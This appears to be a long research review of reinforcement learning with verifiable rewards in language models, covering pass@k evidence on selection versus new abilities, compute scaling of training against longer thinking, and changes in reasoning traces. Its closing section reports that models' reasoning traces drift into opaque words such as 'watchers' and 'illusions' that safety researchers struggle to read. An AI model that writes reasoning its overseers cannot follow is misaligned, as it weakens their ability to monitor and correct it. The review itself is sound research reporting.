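Base models do not always score higher at large k. In the same paper, a version trained with the Reinforce++ algorithm reached 69.7% at k = 256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on grade-school problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 gain amounts to three problems out of 128, so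 it shows at most that coverage did not shrink.

Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activations. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, so training made the model answer correctly more often without making its internal signal of an arithmetic mistake noticeably clearer. This favours selection, although the test covered only one kind of signal in one small model.

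### How training loses solutions

In the reinforcement learning described so far, a correct approach that the model already favours appears in more rollouts than a rare one, so it receives more reward and becomes still more common. The rare approach may be equally valid, but it gradually disappears from the rollouts. If it was the only approach that worked on some other problem, the model can no longer solve that problem.

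*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why so much training has this effect. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero, about 1.5 when p is 2%, and less than a trillionth when p is 12.5%, which is a natural estimate if one rollout in eight succeeds. Once a problem has yielded one success in eight rollouts, further training on it can hardly improve pass@256, but can still make the model's attempts more alike.

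Researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later computation went into problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

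This decline combines gains and losses. Chen and colleagues found that the model learned to solve some problems early in training that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The falling total therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new, although Yue and colleagues had interpreted it that way.

To separate the gains from the losses, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO gets no signal from such groups, so they gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. This made the sampled wrong attempts less likely and left more probability for other outputs, including solutions the model had rarely or never tried. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's level. Training only on problems the model had already solved tended to lower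 pass@256.

They turned this into a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems and skips nearly solved ones.

| Benchmark | Base model, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 | Weighted method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The AIME gain over the base model is three problems out of 30. On two other benchmarks, the weighted method matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points, so it mostly prevented losses. Its single-attempt accuracy was also somewhat lower than GRPO's. On OlympiadBench, one of those two benchmarks, it scored 37.1% at k = 1, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

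Sampling more randomly after training doesn't fully restore the lost solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, until the trained model's output was as unpredictable as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also increased rollouts per question during training from 8 to 32, which helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

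*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that an ordinary reward for correct answers only makes known solutions more reliable, so developers should treat preserving rare solutions and discovering new ones as two further, separate jobs. Losing rare solutions matters most when a model will make many attempts and there is a way to pick out the right one, such as a test suite for code, while a user who takes the first answer benefits from the same training.

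### Reliable steps and longer chains

The strongest argument on the other side is that training can make new solutions practical even if it only makes existing successes more common, because those successes can be single steps instead of whole solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes all ten with probability 0.3^10, or about six times in a million. It has a 0.15% chance of succeeding in 256 attempts, and would need about 117,000 attempts for an even chance. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 0.9^10 of the time, or 35%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but before training it was very unlikely to complete the whole solution in any ordinary number of attempts.

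Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented algebra systems that a model could not have memorised. One encodes movements along a line in a cipher, and another adds the positions of three lettered rotors. They trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on problems that required two to five operations.

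The researchers counted a model as unable to solve a problem if it failed all 128 attempts, which puts its true success rate below about 2.3%. They counted it as able once it succeeded at least 12.5% of the time. By this standard, 22.6% of the previously unsolvable problems became solvable, and the models then solved them 60% of the time on average. Accuracy on a whole problem closely followed the product of the accuracies on its steps, as expected from the argument. Here too, the gains came with losses, as some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had already mastered.

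Whether these abilities count as new still depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues give the example of a five-step problem where a model has a 30% chance of getting each step right, and so a 0.24% chance of solving the whole problem. In 128 attempts, that model has a 27% chance of solving it at least once, so it would usually count as unable. With the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed on the AIME, the chance is 92%, and the model would count as able. If the problem had ten such steps, the model would count as unable with either number of attempts. The case for new abilities therefore gets stronger as the number of steps grows, though the experiment stopped at five.

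### Longer training and a little teaching

Alternatively, the experiments behind the selection argument may have been too short or badly run. Liu, Diao and colleagues take this view in *ProRL* (2025). As summarised by Cai, Fang and colleagues in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), *ProRL* found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to solve.

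How carefully the training is done must matter more than how long it runs. Coverage fell steadily between steps 150 and 450 in the run by Yue and colleagues, and between the fifth and twentieth passes in the run by Chen and colleagues. Neither run used a KL penalty, but when Yue and colleagues added a small one, pass@1 was about the same and pass@128 was much lower. They left open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

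Cai and colleagues keep the training short and change the data. They first let the student model attempt each problem up to 256 times to find the ones it never or almost never solves. A teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the student learns to imitate them. Next, they train the student with GRPO on problems suited to its current level. They run this cycle three times.

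In experiments on five models with seven or eight billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five experiments, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved. The models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

This is good evidence that a model can gain abilities it didn't start with, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning added them. Yue and colleagues had already argued that imitating a teacher can expand what a model can do, and even a few dozen of the teacher's solutions could introduce methods the student lacked. Cai and colleagues compare their models with the base models and with ordinary RLVR, but not with models that only imitated the teacher.

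Their baselines also look too low. They report that Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2025 problems on the first attempt and 12.2% within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues measured 20.8% on the first attempt for the base version of the same model. A strict limit on output length or a problem with reading the answers could explain the difference. If so, the model may have solved some of the new problems because it learned to finish and present its answers. Ordinary RLVR, with no teacher, raised the same model's pass@256 on that exam to 36.7%, higher than the curriculum's 33.3%. This would be a large expansion from reinforcement learning alone, but it depends on the same doubtful baseline.

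Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. The base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, not just in the usual place. Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning after a short training run therefore comes from how the model presents its answers.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Pass@k shows which problems a model can solve but not what training changed. To find what changed, Zhang and colleagues gave the base model small parts of the trained model's behaviour and measured how much accuracy it gained. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior fine-tuning, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and in each experiment they tried to recover some of that 9.3-point gain.

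In the main experiment, both models processed the same text at every token. The software sampled the next token from the base model unless the two models disagreed on the most likely one, in which case it used the trained model's top choice. They disagreed at about 4% of positions. Accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

| What the base model received | AIME pass@1 |
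|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| The same opening, and its own first choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| "Wait" and "Re" inserted by fixed rules | 2.3% |
| Full reinforcement learning, for comparison | 19.3% |

The trained model almost always begins with "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model begin with just "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training. The opening presumably leads the model to write patient, exploratory text instead of a quick calculation. Since the word can be supplied without any training, this part of the gain fits well with the view that training selects among existing abilities.

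The trained model's later token choices added another 5.2 points. Their effects extended far beyond the chosen tokens because the base model continued from each one. The base model's responses grew from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's. In one response, the base model had just given 809 as the total when the trained model supplied the token "Wait", and the base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

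Stopping to check more often does not seem to explain why the trained model succeeds. The trained model does use "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted the word by rule, accuracy fell by more than half. One rule added it whenever the base model began a new section straight after a formula, which often interrupted reasoning that was going well. Words like "Wait" made up only 2.6% of the borrowed tokens in a sample of successful responses, while about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

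The simplest form of the selection theory also failed. If training only makes likely solutions more likely, a sampling method should be able to do the same without training. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling, which picks whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so a response twice as likely as another is picked 16 times as often. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, this recovered 18% of the gain from training. On the AIME, it did no better than always taking the base model's most likely token. The best response by the trained model's standard was often not the base model's most probable one.

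The transplant kept more variety than full training did. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly misses significance over the base model. Much of the loss of diversity seems avoidable in principle, but the method takes a lot of computation because it runs both models for every token.

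Measurements of the weights also suggest a small change. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reduced each matrix of weight changes to its single strongest direction and rescaled it. The resulting models averaged about 99% of the fully trained models' performance. The same reduction did not work for fine-tuning or distillation, which changed the weights by ten to a hundred times as much. A small change can still matter a great deal, because four per cent of a 6,000-token response is about 240 choices, and the base model on its own makes many of them differently.

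### What counts as new

The two sides disagree more about what counts as a new ability than about the results. Yue and colleagues count an ability as new only if the base model would not have produced a solution in hundreds of attempts, while Wang and colleagues count it as new if success goes from too rare to observe to frequent enough to use. A model that improves from one success in 400 attempts to one in two has gained no new ability by the stricter standard, but in practice it has gained one for anyone who can't check 400 answers.

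Results with a large sampling budget favour the view that training only selects among existing abilities, while results with a small one favour the view that it adds new ones. The right budget depends on the question. A developer choosing between reinforcement learning and repeated sampling of the base model needs a k (the number of samples per problem) that matches the available compute, and has to compare the returns to training and sampling compute. Someone asking whether RLVR could give a model entirely new abilities needs the largest feasible k and a check on the reasoning.

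For small models trained with ordinary recipes, selection among existing abilities explains most of the measured gain in mathematics. Some experiments did find that training added new abilities, but the effects were modest, and the largest came from training that used a teacher model. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the leading labs now train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning.

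They also didn't involve long agent tasks, where the argument from composition should be strongest. If all 249 turns of Microsoft AI's median software engineering rollout had to go right, an agent that was 95% reliable per turn would finish about three times in a million, and one that was 99.9% reliable would finish 78% of the time. The true difference is smaller because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but training can make repair more reliable too. Yue and colleagues suggest that working in an environment over many turns could also give a model experience that its original training didn't include, since files, tools and error messages contain text the model would not have written.

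Measuring this with pass@k would take a lot of compute time. Microsoft AI's software rollouts take a median of 93 minutes, so 256 attempts at one task would take more than 16 days if run one after another. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, partly because a failed attempt there takes only a few minutes.

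## What more training compute buys, compared with longer thinking

Developers can raise a model's score by giving it more reinforcement learning or by letting it think longer. They pay for the training once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. The two gains are hard to separate because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use long reasoning well, so part of the gain from training appears only when the model thinks longer.

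### Gains at the same length and gains from longer traces

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) separated the gains from training and from longer thinking for one early reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ord used published results and assumed that Anthropic had built the model from the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. Sonnet 3.5's single point lay slightly below that line. The vertical distance from that point to the line is the gain at a fixed length, and the rise along the line from there is the gain from longer traces.

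| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer traces | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

In an earlier analysis of the same data, Anson Ho and Arden Berg credited about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. They counted all of Sonnet 3.7's improvement with thinking switched off as a gain from training. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer output.

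The longest traces on MATH level 5 were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. The older model was not made to write that much, so the data don't show how it would have scored if it had. The gain from longer traces therefore comes from training and inference together, since training made the long traces useful and the user pays for them. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning for the first reasoning models cost roughly 1% as much as pre-training, the text-prediction stage. That is a very small increase compared with a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer.

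### Ord's estimate from the o1 charts

Later that month, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* used the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement to estimate the gain from further training. In the charts, accuracy on the AIME rises from about 20% to 80% with about 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with about 100 times more reinforcement learning compute.

The training line is about half as steep as the line for longer thinking. Because compute is on a logarithmic axis, the same improvement requires squaring the increase in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more thinking, so it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ten times more reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as three times more thinking.

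10,000 is a round figure. A straight line through the quoted training percentages gives about 4,300. An S-shaped curve, where each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, gives about 11,000.

Ord checked the estimate against later OpenAI models. A chart from the o3 launch shows o1's training over a thousandfold increase in compute and o3's over a further tenfold. Accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over the whole range, which matches the estimate well. OpenAI also plotted both models' scores at different trace lengths. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts.

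GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third as many tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had received ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but Ord has no figure for that, so the comparison is weak support. Released models also differ in other ways, and if some of GPT-5's advantage came from those differences, reinforcement learning contributed even less than the rule suggests.

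Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Two earlier studies suggest that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000 times to give the same boost, and squaring that gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The millionfold figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because it combines two rough estimates and one of the studies is about board games.

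### When another tenfold increase stops being cheap

Poor returns didn't matter much at first because reinforcement learning started with so little compute. Suppose it begins at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold at a time.

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a multiple of pre-training | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the latest tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
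| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as tripling the number of thinking tokens. The first increase adds 9% to the cost of training, which is a bargain for a company that would otherwise have to triple its serving costs. Going from 1 to 10 times the pretraining compute multiplies the cost of training by 5.5. In October, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version from a month later, allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

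Expensive training can still be the better choice for a popular model. The step from 1 to 10 adds 4.5 times the previous training cost, while tripling the tokens adds twice the serving cost. If every answer needs the extra thinking, training is cheaper when serving the model without that thinking would cost more than 2.25 times what the developer has already spent on training. Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on deployment than on training.

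### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning lets models solve new tasks largely by making longer outputs productive. It disputes the 10,000 figure and the idea that the cost of long traces will last.

Its first objection is that the data are limited. Ord read slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The paper version of Ord's analysis had already addressed the missing numbers by including a later copy of the o1 charts, on which OpenAI marked relative compute and confirmed the hundredfold range. But the evidence is still only two training charts from one company, both showing AIME results.

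Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms have probably improved the returns. It cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), in which scores rose more than twice as steeply with training compute under a new recipe, ScaleRL, as under GRPO. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, which would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold, the same as for inference. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show that the slope can vary but not what it is at the leading labs.

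OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so later progress is plausible. A better algorithm could make the line steeper, so that every further increase in compute raises the score by more than it would have before. If it only halves the compute needed to reach each score, the next tenfold increase will still raise the score by the same small amount.

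Epoch AI's strongest evidence is that the cost of thinking has fallen. On its FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

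The fall comes partly from cheaper chips, more efficient inference software, and small models learning from the reasoning traces of large ones. Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model trained with a penalty for thinking time subtracted from its reward. On the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its traces again.

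Epoch AI warns that the trend could slow, because there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent. Distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the measured fall may be larger than the real one.

Ord's point about the newest capabilities is compatible with even a rapid fall in cost. A user who can wait two years avoids most of the cost, but anyone who needs the hardest tasks done now has to pay for the longest traces. Leading models have improved greatly since GPT-5, but their developers haven't published how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, better base models or longer thinking, so it doesn't settle the argument either.

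### One bit per rollout

Ord's explanation for the poor returns is that a grader gives the model very little information. He makes the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a verdict of pass or fail carries on average

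H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10%, and 0.08 when p is 1%. At 1%, a success would be very informative, worth 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred attempts. The other 99 verdicts confirm what anyone would have expected and carry about 0.01 bits each.

Pre-training provides information at every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can provide at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that it still provides about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict most of the text. A rollout of 10,000 tokens with an even chance of success provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than Ord's estimate for pre-training. That factor rises to about 370,000 if the model succeeds only 1% of the time, and to at least 3 million for an agent that writes a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded.

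These figures limit how much the model can learn from the verdicts, but they don't measure how useful that information is. As Ord says, whether an attempt worked always matters for the task, while much of the information in web text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced at most one bit about correctness per rollout, or 5.3 million bits in all (about 0.7 megabytes), yet it turned a base model into a strong reasoner. This is easier to understand if training mostly selects among existing abilities, because choosing between methods takes much less information than describing them.

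Gaining little information per unit of compute also doesn't explain why Ord's training line is less steep. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training, its line would move to the right on the chart but keep the same slope. The line flattens only if the information gained per unit of compute keeps falling during training. Rollouts that grow longer during training would have that effect, but it isn't clear they grow fast enough to account for the difference.

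Developers can also give the model more than one bit of feedback. Rubrics and partial credit distinguish degrees of success, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. The text hints Cursor used add information where the model made a mistake, and on-policy distillation adds it at every token.

Ord suspects that the lack of information will limit breadth more than depth, so models will become excellent at the tasks developers train them on and improve less elsewhere. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. This partly fits Ord's suspicion, but imitating worked solutions caused broader losses than reinforcement learning did, even though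 every token of a worked solution provides information. So breadth must also depend on what the information is about and how well it suits the model.

### ScaleRL and its ceiling

Ord's lines can't stay straight forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

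R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 0.61. If the model starts at 0.25, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the score is 0.43 after 2,000 hours, 0.49 after 4,000, 0.58 after 20,000 and 0.59 after 40,000. Doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 hours adds six points, but doubling from 20,000 to 40,000 adds less than two.

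Khatri and colleagues tested whether the early part of a training run predicts the rest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours and measured its success every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

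The performance ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing the numerical mismatch between generation and training. Larger batches also raised it. But once the researchers combined their best choices, reversing any one of them mostly slowed training and hardly changed the ceiling, so several of the fixes may address the same weakness.

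Allowing the model to write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 made training slower at first but raised the performance it could eventually reach. A model with room for longer traces therefore has more to gain from training, so training and longer thinking are not simple substitutes. Starting with a better model helped even more, as the larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

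### Predicting further and in other domains

ScaleRL's predictions extrapolated from a run by a factor of two or three, on problems like those used in training, while Ord's estimate covers a factor of 10,000. Two studies from October 2026 show how hard it is to predict over longer ranges and in other domains.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off, so the straight line overestimated its scores. Predictions were reliable on mathematics benchmarks but much less so on coding and planning.

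A linear trend over the range of training compute a developer has tested reveals little about where scores will stop improving. Meta reports that Muse Spark's scores on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Pass@16 and accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose. This is good evidence that returns can stay predictable in a commercial model, but it doesn't show for how long.

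Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the question in two video games, without language models, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They found average game scores hard to predict. They then compared agents in pairs on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings as in chess. The ratings rose by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held when they extended it to a hundred times as much compute. Ord's slope might also look different on another scale, since he measured AIME accuracy. In one of the two games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

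### Reinforcement learning's share of training

Few developers say how they divide their training compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart showing about equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) describes a model that had 20 times more reinforcement learning than the previous version and used more compute for post-training as a whole than for pre-training its base model.

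Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by the online-course company DataCamp that Cursor's own post-training accounted for about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. The figure is an outsider's guess and may include Cursor's additional text-prediction training on code. Cursor also started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a company that gets its base model from someone else will use most of its own compute on the later stages.

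OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how they split training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In November 2025, Ord thought their reinforcement learning compute had not quite caught up with pre-training but was probably close. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the labs were concentrating on reinforcement learning compute and getting major gains from it. The firm's estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their computing power cover everything the companies run, so they don't show the split for any one model.

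Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on whether compute is measured in calculations or chip time, because generating rollouts leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that divides its calculations equally between the two stages spends two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

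The best split of training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning probably changes with the total budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with small language models that play chess. They pre-trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces written as sequences of moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best move. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, the base model was too weak to benefit much from rewards. As the budget grew, further pre-training added less, and reinforcement learning became the better use of additional compute.

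That result holds for success on the first attempt. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, additional pre-training often helped more than additional reinforcement learning. The theoretical study *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises at first as the budget grows, but it later falls, and pre-training always gets the most compute. Small chess models and a simplified calculation are not a reliable guide to how frontier labs should divide their compute.

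More pre-training also made reinforcement learning more effective. In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised a model's score more if it had been pre-trained on more games. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better text prediction also led to better results after reinforcement learning in Cursor's commercial model. The slope that Ord measured may therefore apply only to the base models OpenAI was using at the time, and a developer that gains little from reinforcement learning can gain more by building a better base model. In May 2026, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

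## How the reasoning text changes under training

Training that rewards only the final answer still changes the reasoning, because any way of writing that correlates with correct answers can become more common, whether or not a person can follow it. Traces usually get longer and contain more checking. Some also switch between languages or use many words in strange ways.

### Longer traces and more checking

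The best-documented early case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting, yet its average response grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

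DeepSeek says the model developed these changes on its own because they raised its reward. A longer trace lets the model try another approach or catch an error, and R1-Zero's reward didn't penalize the extra tokens. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the late surge in "wait" may partly reflect the higher limit. GRPO also penalizes long failures only lightly, which could have added length without improving the reasoning.

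MAI-Thinking-1 is a useful newer case because it was not trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI raised its rollout limit in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and compared traces from weaker and stronger checkpoints. The answer to one AIME problem is the sum of three possible values of a number k. The weaker checkpoint guessed values from the numbers in the question and answered 704. The stronger one derived four candidates, tested each, rejected 512 because it broke a condition in the question, and correctly answered 240. On programming tasks, stronger checkpoints regularly ran the unit tests, while weaker ones only reviewed their changes. Microsoft AI chose these excerpts as illustrations, so they don't show how common each behavior was.

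Counting words like "wait" is a poor way to measure this kind of checking. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's own word choices. They also cite work in which suppressing such words shortened responses without making them less accurate. In *Logic-RL* (2025), "verify" and "re-evaluate" were associated with better results but "recheck" with worse ones, probably because the model wrote "recheck" when it was unsure of its answer.

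### Mixed languages

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of this behavior by comparing related models at different stages of training. Given 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched languages on 14.8% of them and its chat version on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family trained with RLVR, switched on 77.4%. It switched on only 0.6% of the problems in English, so it seems to reason in English by default.

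The proposed cause of language mixing is the reward. In another model's training run, Li and colleagues found that mixed-language rollouts scored higher than single-language rollouts in the same group, so GRPO reinforced them. Mixing can also save tokens. For example, the English word "undefined" is one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing increases with task difficulty, while final answers tend to stay in the language of the question. This would be expected if the reward constrains the answer but not the reasoning.

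Mixing languages doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to reason only in Chinese, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but it did better on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. *Logic-RL* found that mixing languages significantly reduced reasoning ability. A habit that helped on the training problems can evidently carry over to problems where it hurts.

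Some developers pay the model to stick to one language. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. Microsoft AI had a further reason to act, because foreign words appeared as its traces grew longer and coincided with widening disagreement between the programs that generate and train on rollouts. Its language reward was

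0.5 × max(1 − 0.005n, 0)

where n is the number of non-English words in the trace. Twenty such words cost the model 0.05, and 200 or more cost it the full 0.5.

### Odd wording

According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found that words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" appeared far more often in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models than in normal English. It was hard to tell what the words meant in the traces.

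Bronson Schoen reads such traces for Apollo. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about a podcast interview with him, reports that use of these words rose sharply during training. Schoen estimates that they have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time. "Craft" often seems to mean putting together the answer the user will see, but "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a mathematics problem with no apparent connection to it.

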